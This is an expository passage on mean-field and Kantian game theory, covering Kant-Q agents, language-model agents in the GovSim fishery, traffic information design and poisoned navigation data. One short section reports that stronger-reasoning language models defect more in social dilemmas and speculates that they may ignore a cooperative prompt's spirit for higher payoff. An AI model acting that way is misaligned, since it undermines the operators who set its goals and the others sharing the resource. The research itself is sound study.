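Real fisheries have a finite number of fishers, each with some influence on the average effort. Ignoring that influence usually lowers their payoff very little. Suppose N players play the effort game and all choose 1/2, as they would in a continuum. A player who accounted for their own effect on the average would choose slightly less, but would gain only 1/(N(N+2)) of their payoff. That is 0.8% with ten players and 0.01% with a hundred.

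The opposite mistake lowers a player's payoff much more. In a continuum where everyone else chooses 1/2, a player who cut back to 1/3, the planner's choice, would earn 0.111 instead of 0.125, a loss of 11%.

Several theorems establish similar approximations for dynamic games. *An Epsilon-Nash Equilibrium for Non-linear Markov Games* (Basna, Hilbert and Kolokoltsov, 2014) shows that if N players follow the mean-field policy, no player can gain more than order 1/N by changing policy. It also covers the case in which one player has different preferences from the rest. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that both of their mixed equilibria are approximate equilibria in large finite populations. For the mixed-population model, this result requires both groups to be large.

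*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) compares "cognizant" strategies, in which a player tracks everything that happens in the population, with "oblivious" ones, in which a player responds only to their own state and treats the rest of the population as constant. Under suitable conditions, the advantage of a cognizant strategy disappears as the population grows.

A player can have a negligible effect on the whole population and still affect the players nearby. *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2018) models drivers, fishers or food vendors who move between many locations. Their payoff depends on the resource at their location and on how many others are there. They visit too few locations to learn much about the rest, so they decide whether to stay based on what they see locally and what they expect elsewhere.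 If crowding always lowers payoffs, each player leaves once the number of others there exceeds a threshold that depends on the local resource. In equilibrium, the value players expect from moving must match what movers receive.

A large finite population can also have equilibria with no counterpart in the mean-field limit. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. The threat can work for any finite number of players if everyone notices a single defection, but it disappears in the limit.

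#### Noise makes players negligible

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) shows how imperfect observation removes these extra equilibria. In the model, new players keep replacing old ones, and each player chooses an action on arrival and keeps it for life. In one example, players choose whether to contribute to a public good. Each player's payoff is the share of the population that contributes, minus c if that player contributes.

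If newcomers see exactly what everyone is doing, they can follow the rule "contribute only if everyone else does". A single free rider then causes all later arrivals to free ride, and contributions die out as the old players leave. A very patient free rider receives about 1/2 on average during this decline, while a contributor receives 1 − c. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if c is below about 1/2 (the exact threshold is 1/(2+r), where r is the discount rate), whatever the population size.

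Now suppose each newcomer sees only ten randomly chosen people. In a population of a million, the chance that this sample includes a particular free rider is about one in 100,000. People cannot reliably punish a free rider they do not see, so nobody contributes once the population is large enough.

Iijima and Oyama prove this more generally. For any margin ε, in every equilibrium of a sufficiently large population, each player's action is within ε of optimal under the false belief that their choice has no effect on the population. A related theorem shows that the equilibria of the mean-field model are approximate equilibria of the large finite game, so acting on the false belief is almost optimal in the finite game too.

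The result has several conditions:

- Players choose from a finite set of actions, and payoffs change smoothly as the population changes.
- Players see only a noisy signal of what the population is doing, and a small change in the population can cause only a proportionally small change in the probabilities of different signals. A random sample meets this condition, while perfect observation does not.
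- The noise stays the same as the population grows. If it shrinks too quickly, a single player's action becomes visible again.
- The related theorem also requires that what players infer from each signal converges at a uniform rate as the population grows.

Noise can also determine which outcome a population reaches when choices are complements. Suppose joining a market gives a payoff equal to the share of people who have joined, and staying out gives 0.4. The game can have many equilibria if players are perfectly informed, but Iijima and Oyama find only one when players are patient, the noise is small and the population is large enough. In that equilibrium, players choose the action that would be better if every share from 0 to 1 were equally likely. Joining would then give 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.4, so all newcomers join even if nobody has joined yet. A minority that had already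 joined would not change the final outcome, unlike the committed hoarders in the API example, whose number decided whether everyone hoarded.

#### When the limit misleads

The outcome of the common ecosystem changes sharply in the limit of infinitely many players. Any finite number of players keeps some of the stock, but a continuum of correctly informed players loses all of it. Iijima and Oyama's theorem does not cover this case because payoffs in the ecosystem fall to minus infinity as the stock runs out.

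The outcome can also change sharply because players are close to a collapse. In Vahmian and Paarporn's game, several greedy authorities extract from a resource that one responsible population helps to restore. People in the responsible population choose between low and high consumption based on the payoff of each, and a policy such as a subsidy can change these payoffs when the resource is scarce. In the symmetric equilibrium, the resource survives any number of greedy authorities if low consumption still has the higher payoff when the resource is nearly gone and everyone else in the responsible population already consumes little.

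Let d denote this advantage of low consumption, and let e denote the advantage of high consumption when the resource is abundant and the others consume little. If d is positive, the resource level approaches d/(d+e) as the number of greedy authorities grows. If d is zero or negative, the resource level falls towards zero. With e = 2.1, 28% of the resource is preserved when d = 0.8, 9% when d = 0.2, and none when d = −1. There is also an upper limit on d, because too strong an incentive can make the resource swing between abundance and near-depletion.

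When d is positive and there are many greedy authorities, together they extract exactly as much as the responsible population can restore if all its members consume little. Any further extraction would destroy the resource and leave every authority with nothing, so even one that takes a thousandth of the total has a selfish reason not to take more.

When extraction exactly equals restoration, the resource can settle at any level from zero to d/(d+e), and Vahmian and Paarporn assume it settles at the top of this range. An authority that even slightly overestimated the responsible population's capacity could destroy the resource.

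## Players who reason as if others will act as they do

A Kantian player picks the action that would be best if all relevant players took it. In the effort game from the previous section, a player who puts in effort a earns a(1 − m) − a²/2, where m is the average effort. Selfish players settle at an effort of 1/2, while Kantians choose 1/3. A Kantian may know that one player's effort does not change m, so Kantians seem able to choose less effort without making the kind of mistake that the believers in the common ecosystem made.

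### The Kantian question

In 1975 the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont asked why people, at least in some countries, do not leave their beer cans on the beach. A single can makes no noticeable difference, and carrying it to a bin is a nuisance. As Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017) recount in *A brave new world?*, Laffont answered that people follow Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

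To test for a Nash equilibrium, we consider what a player would gain by changing their action alone. A Kantian considers what they would gain if everyone made the same change. When all players are alike, an action is a simple Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone to take a different one. In the effort game, this equilibrium is an effort of 1/3, which is also what a planner would choose for everyone.

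When players differ, it may make little sense for them all to take the same action, because a trawler and a rowing boat cannot catch the same amount. The economist John Roemer therefore proposed in 2010 that Kantians compare proportional changes. A set of actions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone to multiply their action by the same factor. Under suitable conditions the result is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. A set of actions that are all zero also qualifies, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so theorists have to add the assumption that players pick the better equilibrium.

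Players who follow the same rule may still act differently if the rule involves chance. In the El Farol game, going out pays ½ minus the share of people at the bar. If everyone had to do the same thing, staying home would be best. If everyone can instead go with the same probability, the best probability is 1/4, which gives each player 1/16 on average, compared with 0 in the Nash equilibrium. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) studies Kantian rules written as programs and finds that they can raise the expected payoff in Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which a player wins a prize only by being the one person who claims it.

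### Four sources of the same restraint

A player who chooses 1/3 in the effort game may have any of four reasons:

- **A false causal belief:** they think that their choice makes others choose the same.
- **Evidential reasoning:** they think that similar players will probably reach the same conclusion, so their own choice is a sign of what the others choose, though it does not affect them.
- **A preference for universalisable acts:** they care about acting as they would want everyone to act, apart from what it brings about.
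- **A commitment:** they promised to choose 1/3, or a programmer fixed the choice for them.

These reasons have different implications when a player learns what the others have already done. Suppose everyone else writes down their effort and seals it in an envelope. An official tells the last player that the envelopes are final, and later opens them and announces that the average effort is 1/3.

Once the envelopes are final, players with the false causal belief have no reason to hold back unless they think they can change the past. Evidential reasoners still hold back, because a choice can be evidence of something that has already happened. Once they know the average, their own choice gives them no further evidence about it, so they switch to the selfish best reply, an effort of 2/3, and earn 0.222 instead of 0.167.

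Players with the preference or the commitment hold back even after the announcement. The official could tell them apart by raising the reward for high effort. A player with the preference will switch to high effort if the reward is large enough, while a player with the commitment will hold back until someone releases them from it.

| Source of restraint | Envelopes final but unopened | Average announced | What ends the restraint |
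|---|---|---|---|
| False causal belief | Stops | Stops | Learning that the others can no longer react |
| Evidential reasoning | Holds back | Stops | Learning what the others chose |
| Preference | Holds back | Holds back | A high enough price |
| Commitment | Holds back | Holds back | Release from the commitment |

The believers in the common ecosystem thought that their own catch could destroy the stock directly, whatever the other players did, so none of these descriptions fits them exactly.

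### Evidential reasoning in a large population

A single player's influence on the average vanishes as the population grows, but the evidence that their choice provides need not. Suppose a player thinks that a share ρ (rho) of the population will choose as they do, while the rest choose an average effort of n. The player then expects an average of ρa + (1−ρ)n and maximises

a(1 − ρa − (1−ρ)n) − a²/2,

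which gives a = (1 − (1−ρ)n)/(1 + 2ρ). With ρ = 0 this is the selfish best reply, and with ρ = 1 it is 1/3. The number of players does not appear in the formula. One exact twin in a population of a million gives a player almost no reason to hold back, whereas 100,000 copies of the same program give each copy a substantial one.

If 10% of players reason this way and correctly believe that only 10% do, each of them puts in 0.457. The members of a cooperative group of the same size chose the same amount in the previous section, although the players here have made no agreement.

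If the 10% mistakenly think that everyone reasons as they do, they choose 1/3 and expect an average of 1/3. The actual average is 0.491, so their first observation contradicts this belief. Players who believe that everyone reasons alike will therefore see the average they expect only if their belief is nearly true.

Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality in 1983. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) compares it with functional decision theory, in which a player considers what conclusion their reasoning should reach, given that others reason the same way. The paper points out that this premise can be literally true for AI agents, because several may run the same source code.

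Causal decision theorists object that restraint is still a mistake. Whatever the others choose, each player would earn more from the selfish best reply, and choosing 1/3 does not cause the others to choose it. Evidential reasoners can answer that a population of people like them earns 0.167 each, while a population of causal reasoners earns 0.125. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is over whether a decision should be guided by what the choice causes or by what someone who makes it should expect to find.

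### Does a Kantian need a false belief?

Roemer holds that Kantians differ from other players in how they optimise and need not differ in what they believe or want. A Nash player takes other people's choices as given, while a Kantian treats them as part of a joint action and looks for the best joint action, without having to believe that the others will follow.

In a 2017 draft, *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who attributes human cooperation to people's capacity for joint intentions. Bezin and Ponthière (2019), in *The tragedy of the commons and socialization*, describe Kantian rationality as compatible with full information.

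Critics question what motivates Kantian players. A player who chooses 1/3 while everyone else chooses 1/2 gives up 11% of their payoff. A well-informed Kantian knows this and accepts the loss, which suggests that they value something besides their payoff. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) describe a debate about whether such behaviour can be rational or must rest on non-material motives. Roemer conceded in a 2020 reply to his critics that he had been ambiguous about Kantian optimisation.

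Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020), in *Universalizing and the we*, model the motive as a preference. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who adopts the Kantian framework receives a psychic payoff from cooperating equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a defector would feel like earning 3 but materially earn 0. This player understands the game correctly and maximises payoffs in the ordinary way, but has unusual preferences.

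A player's preference can also be partly Kantian. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe such a type, *homo moralis*, who maximises a weighted sum of their own payoff and the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. If all players in the effort game gave the second payoff a weight of 10%, they would behave just like the partly altruistic players in the previous section.

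Roemer is right that Kantian behaviour does not require a false belief. It is harder to show that this behaviour comes from a special kind of optimisation rather than a preference. The envelopes cannot distinguish the two, because a player of either kind would still choose 1/3 after the announcement.

Another objection is that the result of the multiplicative test depends on the baseline from which players scale their actions. Fishers could scale their whole catch, or only the part above some minimum. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), Sloev and Lianos show that a suitable choice of minimum actions can turn any interior Pareto-efficient outcome into a Kantian equilibrium. The test therefore can't determine how much each player should give up until someone has chosen the minimums.

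A Kantian could even use this freedom as a bargaining tactic. *Moral Geometry* (2026) analyses a Kantian who chooses the scale before meeting a Nash player who can see it. When choices are strategic complements, the Kantian can get the same outcome as a player who moves first, and earns more than in the Nash equilibrium.

### How many Kantians does it take?

Suppose a share k of the players in the effort game are Kantians who always choose 1/3, and the others choose their best reply, 1 − m. The average is then m = k/3 + (1−k)(1−m), which gives

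m = (1 − 2k/3)/(2 − k).

With 10% Kantians, m falls from 0.500 to 0.491. The Kantians earn 0.114 each and the others 0.129, compared with 0.125 for everyone before.

| Share of Kantians | Average effort | Each Kantian earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | – | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.491 | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| 40% | 0.458 | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| 70% | 0.410 | 0.141 | 0.174 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.167 | – |

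Kantians must make up 40% of the players before they do better than they would if everyone were selfish. Whatever the share of Kantians, the other players earn more than they do, by half the square of the difference between their efforts.

These Kantians follow the plan that would be ideal if everyone were Kantian. In a mixed population, they could instead consider changes from what people actually do, but they would have to decide who else to imagine making the same change. Grafton and colleagues call these players the Kantian's co-movers. The result is a Nash equilibrium if every player imagines changing alone, and a Kantian equilibrium if every player imagines everyone else making the same change. Grafton and colleagues are most interested in an intermediate case, the Kant–Nash equilibrium, in which Kantians imagine only other Kantians changing with them.

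In the effort game the choice of co-movers makes a large difference.

| What the Kantians do | Effort when they are 10% of players | Average effort | Each Kantian earns | Share above which Kantians earn more than 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what would be best if everyone did the same | 0.333 | 0.491 | 0.114 | 40% |
| Imagine everyone scaling their actual effort | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 67% |
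| Imagine only Kantians scaling their actual effort | 0.457 | 0.498 | 0.1251 | None needed |

Kantians who imagine everyone scaling back count how much the selfish majority would cut, so they conclude that a much lower level of effort would be better. But the majority does not cut at all, and the Kantians end up making almost no effort and getting a very low payoff. Kantians who imagine only one another scaling back lose nothing, but they barely change the average.

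#### Climate and grazing

Grafton and colleagues apply the Kant–Nash equilibrium to countries that choose how much to emit. Each country benefits from its own emissions and is harmed by total emissions. They prove that the static version has exactly one such equilibrium. The Kantian countries emit less than the others, as if they had merged into one country that played selfishly against the rest. As the share of Kantians rises, the environment improves and both types of country are better off. The same holds in their dynamic version.

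This result is more hopeful than the usual theory of climate agreements. In standard models with identical countries, only two or three join a stable coalition. But those models explain which countries choose to join, whereas Grafton and colleagues assume that some countries are Kantian, so their result shows that more Kantians would help but doesn't explain why a country would become one.

Some commons do have a minimum share below which Kantians achieve nothing. At the El Farol bar, suppose Kantians go with probability 1/4 and selfish people go whenever it pays. As long as Kantians are less than two-thirds of the population, selfish people bring attendance up to half the population every night, so everyone earns 0. Above two-thirds, there are too few selfish people to bring attendance up to half, and the bar stays pleasant. Each selfish person then earns four times as much as a Kantian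 on average.

### Do Kantians survive competition?

If players copy whoever earns more, Kantians disappear from the effort game, because the other players always earn more than they do. This happens even when Kantians are numerous enough to make everyone better off.

Curry and Roemer, in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, find that the survival of Kantians depends on whether players can signal their type. As Bezin and Ponthière summarise the argument, Kantians have an advantage if they can see whom they are facing and play Nash against Nash players, but Nash players have the advantage if Kantians cannot tell.

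Sloev and Lianos look for a way to protect Kantians without changing how they reason. In their public-good game, two players each choose a contribution, and a selfish player contributes the same amount whatever the other does. Suppose each unit contributed gives both players a benefit of 1, and contributing x costs the contributor x²/2. A selfish player then contributes 1, and two Kantians contribute 2 each.

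| Pair | Kantian scales from zero | Kantian scales from the selfish contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2 each | 2 each |
| One Kantian, one selfish player | Kantian 1.31, selfish player 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| Two selfish players | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

A Kantian who scales contributions from zero gives 1.62 when meeting a selfish player, and the selfish player profits. If the Kantian scales only the part above 1, the selfish player's part stays zero under any factor, so the Kantian sees that no extra contribution would be matched and gives only 1. Under this rule, Kantians never earn less than selfish players, and a population of Kantians can resist invasion by a few selfish ones.

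The protection weakens when more than two players share a resource. With two Kantians and one selfish player, each Kantian contributes 2 under the same rule. The Kantians earn 3 each, more than the 2.5 each that three selfish players would earn, but the selfish player earns 4.5. In a large commons where players see only the total, Kantians cannot limit their restraint to dealings with one another.

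Kantians could still gain by keeping apart from selfish players. If the Kantians in the effort game moved to a resource of their own, they would each earn 0.167 and the selfish players left behind would earn 0.125. Alger and Weibull have shown more generally that some cooperative behaviour survives if players are likely to meet others of their own type. But Kantians do not always drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination. Laslier (2020) showed this with an explicit model of evolution in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, contradicting an earlier claim by Roemer.

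Ways of reasoning can also spread through upbringing. In Bezin and Ponthière's model, shepherds share a pasture and try to pass their own way of reasoning on to their children. Without regulation, Kantians survive in the long run whatever their initial share of the population, because parents adjust their efforts to changing conditions.

Regulation can upset this balance. A quota on sheep reduces crowding, so each sheep yields more, which benefits the selfish shepherds most because they own the most sheep. Selfish parents then try harder to pass on their outlook, while Kantian parents try less hard. Bezin and Ponthière show that a weak quota can reduce the number of Kantians so much that the pasture ends up more crowded than with no quota. A tax on each sheep costs the selfish shepherds more, and in their simulations it increases the share of Kantians.

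They connect this result with a study by the economist Pranab Bardhan, who found that villagers maintained irrigation canals less well where a local government had enforced the rules. This fits the model, but governments may have stepped in where villagers were already cooperating badly.

### Kant-Q

A group of learning agents can reach a Kantian equilibrium without knowing the game. Bharadwaj and colleagues designed Kant-Q for this purpose. It is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation and updates it with experience.

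An ordinary Q-learner corrects its table after every step. A Kant-Q agent does so only when all agents happened to take the same action, which it learns from a single yes-or-no signal. If they all took action a in state s, it replaces the entry Q(s, a) with

(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(reward + γ·the highest entry for the next state),

where α (alpha) is the learning rate and γ (gamma) is the weight on the future. Each entry therefore estimates what the agent would earn if everyone took that action. Outcomes in which one agent exploited the others never enter the table.

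Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games all agents' tables converge to the same values if the agents try every common action often enough. The actions with the highest values form a simple Kantian equilibrium. But if two actions are tied, the agents may keep choosing different ones.

Their first experiment was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two agents. After 300,000 steps, Kant-Q agents always cooperated, while ordinary Q-learners always defected. Q-learners rewarded for the average payoff also cooperated.

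The second experiment used the fishery from GovSim, a test environment in which agents share a lake. Each month an agent requests between 0 and 50 tons of fish. The remaining fish then double, up to 20 tons per agent, and the lake collapses if less than one ton per agent is left. If all agents follow the same policy, the best one from a full lake is to request 10 tons each per month, which gives every agent 120 tons over a year.

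| Method | Number of agents | Months of fishing, out of 12 | Catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 5 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 200 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5 | 5.4 | 50 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning with a group reward, 10% exploration | 5 | 12 | 113 |
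| Q-learning with a group reward, 10% exploration | 200 | 1 | 20 |

With five agents, the group reward nearly matched Kant-Q, but the agents divided the fish unequally because the reward depended only on the total. With 200 agents, the fish lasted only 5.4 months at the best exploration rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried for this method.

Kant-Q worked in the fishery only with shared exploration. The agents agree before training on a seed for their random number generators, so they all try the same random action at every step. When they explore independently, half of their actions are random choices among eight catch sizes. The chance that five agents all pick a particular size that none of them currently prefers is then 1 in 16⁵, or about one in a million per visit, and with 200 agents it is practically zero. Training lasted a million steps.

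With a shared seed, the agents learn like a single agent that tries out policies for the whole group. During training, whatever one agent does, the others do too. Afterwards, each follows a fixed policy, which is a commitment in the sense used above. The experiment shows that an operator who controls every agent can establish a sustainable policy without telling the agents how the lake works, but not that separate agents would discover their common interest.

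Kant-Q also gives no protection against outsiders. If a full lake held 4,000 tons, an outsider among 200 agents that requested 50 tons instead of 10 would receive all 50, and the others would neither identify nor punish it. An outsider present during training does more damage. If it always takes the same large catch, the agents never see a step in which everyone takes less, so they never learn the value of doing so. Their behavior then depends on the random initial values in their tables. A minority of Kant-Q agents in a mixed population would therefore need a signal that covers only its own members.

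### Language models with Kantian prompts

Language models have already learned many arguments for cooperation, so an operator can try to make them Kantian with a prompt. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Ivan Samoylenko tested this with a tragedy of the commons based on AI agents that run locally and share limited computing resources. He compared agents that maximise their own payoff with agents prompted with Kantian formulations, and examined whether adding Kantian agents improved strategies and payoffs.

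Samoylenko concludes that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning, with several qualifications, and that this may be useful in real deployments. The results depended on how he specified the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective than stronger ones.

The effort game suggests why the specification matters so much. "Consider what would happen if everyone acted like you" could mean following the ideal plan, imagining that everyone scales back, or imagining that only other Kantians scale back. If the prompt doesn't specify which, the model has to pick one. With 10% Kantians, the three readings lead to efforts of 0.333, 0.048 and 0.457, respectively.

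A Kantian prompt may also work for reasons that have little to do with Kantian reasoning. For example, a model may take ten tons because the prompt mentions that amount. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, re-examined an earlier finding that such prompts helped language models preserve the resources in GovSim. They found that most of the improvement came from numerical instructions in the prompt, and that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

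This may explain the success of weaker models, which may follow a prompt literally while stronger ones work out that they could earn more by ignoring its spirit. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite several recent findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. In their own experiments, recent models consistently defected in games played only once, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Samoylenko's experiment does not establish this explanation, however. A weaker model might also come closer to the cooperative outcome because it fails to find its best reply.

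Models do not seem to be Kantian without prompting. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave Kantian considerations a weight statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.10 for human subjects in the same games. But GPT-4o was far more averse than people to earning more than its partner, so it could appear cooperative for that reason instead. Training may be able to add a Kantian motive. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* reports that fine-tuning on small synthetic datasets can shift how models play, and uses *homo moralis* as one of its two target types.

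The envelope test would help to show what a prompt has changed. An operator could tell an agent that all the other agents have already used their share of the computing time, and how much they used. If the agent then takes as much as it can, its earlier restraint depended on a belief about the others. If it still holds back, the operator could make extra computing time more valuable and see when, if ever, the agent takes more.

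## Changing behaviour by changing what players are told

A Kantian prompt changes how an agent reasons about a shared resource. A planner can also influence players by changing only what they know. For example, drivers who hear about an accident still want a short journey, but they choose a different road. Most research on this concerns traffic, where the roads are the shared resource and each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. Similar models apply to servers and other networks.

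### Recommendations worth following

Information design means choosing what to tell players, by a rule they know, to change what they do. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) applies it to a continuum of drivers who choose among parallel roads, each of which slows down as more drivers use it. The planner sees the state of the roads, such as whether there has been an accident, but the drivers do not. The planner commits in advance to a rule for what share of drivers to send to each road in each state, then privately recommends a road to each driver.

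Drivers may ignore the recommendation, so the planner needs a rule under which nobody expects to save time by doing so. Such a rule is called obedient. For drivers sent to road r, and for every other road a, it requires

Σ μ(ω) · x_r(ω) · (delay on a in state ω − delay on r in state ω) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states ω, μ(ω) is the probability that drivers give to the state, and x_r(ω) is the share of drivers that the planner sends to r in that state. The share appears in the formula because a recommendation is itself evidence about the state. More elaborate messages would not help the planner, because obedient recommendations can produce any outcome that other messages could.

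For example, suppose a main road takes 50x minutes when a share x of drivers use it, plus 80 minutes if there has been an accident. A side road takes 40 + 50y minutes when a share y use it. Accidents happen on half of all days.

If nobody knows whether there has been an accident, half the drivers take each road, and the average journey is 65 minutes. If everyone knows, 90% take the main road on clear days and 10% on accident days. Journeys then take 45 minutes on clear days and 85 on accident days, so the average is again 65. Full information doesn't shorten the average journey here because each driver ignores the delay they cause to others, so too many take whichever road is better that day.

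A planner can do better by sending 70% of drivers to the main road on clear days and 30% on accident days, which cuts the average journey to 61 minutes. Drivers have good reason to obey, because each expects the assigned road to be faster. Those sent to the main road infer a 70% chance of a clear day, so they expect a journey of 53 minutes on the main road and 61 on the side road. Those sent to the side road infer a 70% chance of an accident, so they expect 69 minutes on the side road and 77 on the main road.

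The rule works only because drivers remain unsure whether there has been an accident. On accident days, 30% of drivers spend 95 minutes on the main road when the side road would take 75, and they would switch if they knew. The planner withholds information they would like to have, though it tells them nothing false.

### When drivers disagree about the odds

Drivers may disagree with the planner about how likely accidents are. In the example, a driver who thinks the chance of an accident is above 70% will ignore a recommendation to take the main road, and one who thinks it is below 30% will ignore a recommendation to take the side road. A planner who expects wider disagreement can choose a rule that drivers will follow across a wider range of beliefs, but this makes the average journey longer.

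| Drivers obey if they put the chance of an accident at | Share sent to the main road on clear days | Share sent there on accident days | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 70% | 70% | 30% | 61 |
| 20% to 80% | 80% | 20% | 62 |
| 15% to 85% | 85% | 15% | 63 |
| Anything | 90% | 10% | 65 |

Under the last rule, the planner recommends the Nash equilibrium for each state. Both roads then take equally long, so nobody has a reason to disobey, whatever they believe. But fully informed drivers would do the same, so the planner no longer has an advantage.

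Hu and Ferguson prove both parts of this pattern for parallel roads whose delays increase linearly with traffic. If the planner can recommend the Nash equilibrium for every state, it has a rule that drivers will obey whatever their beliefs. As the planner allows for more disagreement, the lowest average delay it can achieve stays the same or rises.

A planner with fewer options may have no robust rule. In one of Hu and Ferguson's examples, the planner can only send everyone to road 1. Road 1 takes no time in the first state and 2 units in the second, while road 2 takes 2 units in the first and 1 in the second. Drivers obey only if they think the first state has a probability of at least one third. If the planner's estimate is exactly one third, drivers whose estimate is even slightly lower will disobey. In simulations with five roads and five states, Hu and Ferguson found that the planner's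 results got worse as they required more robustness, and that for some networks no rule was robust enough.

### How many drivers should know?

A planner can also get the 61-minute average by telling some drivers the truth and the rest nothing. In the table below, informed drivers learn each day whether there has been an accident, and the others know only that accidents happen on half of all days.

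| Share of drivers informed | Average journey when informed (minutes) | Average journey when uninformed | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| 40% | 55 | 65 | 61 |
| 60% | 60 | 65 | 62 |
| 80% | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 100% | 65 | – | 65 |

The average journey is shortest when 40% of drivers are informed, because traffic then splits the same way as under the planner's recommendations. Between 40% and 80%, an uninformed driver would still gain by getting the information, but the average journey gets longer as more drivers become informed. Above 80%, the information no longer gives anyone an advantage.

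Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, find two such thresholds in the share of informed drivers, using a model where an accident makes the main road more sensitive to traffic instead of adding a fixed delay. Below one threshold, informed and uninformed drivers both do better than if nobody knew about accidents, and the informed gain more. Above it, both groups have the same costs. Beyond the other threshold, which is never higher than the first, informing more drivers no longer reduces the average cost and may raise it. Liu and colleagues note that in 1991 Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan had found, in a traffic simulation, that the best share of drivers to inform was below 100%.

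Uninformed drivers benefit in this model, unlike in my table's simpler example, because informed drivers leave the main road when extra traffic would slow it most. Uninformed drivers in the model also have a small misconception. They know how often the others receive accident reports but do not account for these reports coinciding with accidents, so the main road looks worse to them than it is.

### Information that hurts those who receive it

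In the cases so far, accident reports never made the drivers who received them worse off, though they sometimes hurt other drivers. But drivers can be worse off after learning about a new route. Suppose 30 drivers travel from A to B, either through C or through D. The links from A to C and from D to B each take 0.1 minutes for each driver using them, while the links from C to B and from A to D always take 2 minutes. Fifteen drivers use each route, and everyone arrives in 3.5 minutes.

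There is also a shortcut from C to D that takes almost no time, but nobody knows about it. The first driver to discover it can go from A to C to D to B in about 3 minutes. If eight drivers know about it, they crowd the two links that slow down with traffic, so their journeys take 3.8 minutes and those of the other 22 drivers take 3.9. The eight would have been better off if none of them had learned of the shortcut, but none would gain by giving it up alone. Once ten drivers know, everyone takes 4 minutes, and this stays the same if more find out.

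Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, named this effect after the classic Braess paradox, in which building a new road makes everyone's journey longer. They prove that the paradox cannot occur on a network made of linearly independent parts joined end to end, but that some combination of delays produces it on any other network. A part is linearly independent if every route through it has a link that no other route uses. The paradox therefore cannot occur on two parallel roads, but it can on the network with the shortcut.

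Better traffic data do not necessarily prevent Braess' paradox. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual vehicles whose drivers relied either on their own past journeys or on information like that from a navigation app. The classic paradox occurred in both cases.

### Falsified delays

An attacker who falsifies traffic reports can redirect drivers, as a planner can. In a Wardrop equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of a continuum of drivers, all the routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route is faster. *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (Pan and Zhu, 2022) studies an attacker who corrupts a navigation service's traffic and demand data. In the resulting poisoned Wardrop equilibrium, the routes in use take the same time according to the false data, but not in reality.

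In the two-server example from an earlier section, the delay is x on server A and y + 0.2 on server B, so users normally put 60% of the load on A, and everyone waits 0.6. Suppose an attacker subtracts 0.4 from every report of the delay on A. Users move to A until it carries 80% of the load and the reported delay is 0.4 on both servers. Users of A actually wait 0.8, twice as long as users of B, and the average wait rises to 0.72.

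Pan and Zhu measure the damage with the poisoned price of anarchy, which is the total delay under attack divided by the lowest total delay a planner could achieve with no attack. The lowest possible average wait in the example is 0.595, so the attack raises the ratio from 1.01 to 1.21.

Sensitivity analysis shows how much damage a small falsification does. If the attacker adds e to the reported delay on A, the load on A becomes 0.6 − e/2 and the average wait becomes

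0.6 − 0.1e + e²/2.

At first, each 0.01 that the attacker subtracts from the report adds about 0.001 to the average wait, but the squared term soon makes the wait grow faster. Adding a little to the report shortens the average wait, which is lowest at e = 0.1.

In a large network, Pan and Zhu obtain these slopes by differentiating the equilibrium conditions, which avoids recomputing the equilibrium for every possible attack. The method requires delays that rise smoothly with traffic, and it can fail where a route is just about to come into use. An attacker can use the slopes to choose which data to falsify, and a defender could use them to choose which data to protect. In the model, the attacker also keeps the reported total traffic unchanged to pass a simple consistency check, and incurs a penalty that grows as the false data move further from the truth.

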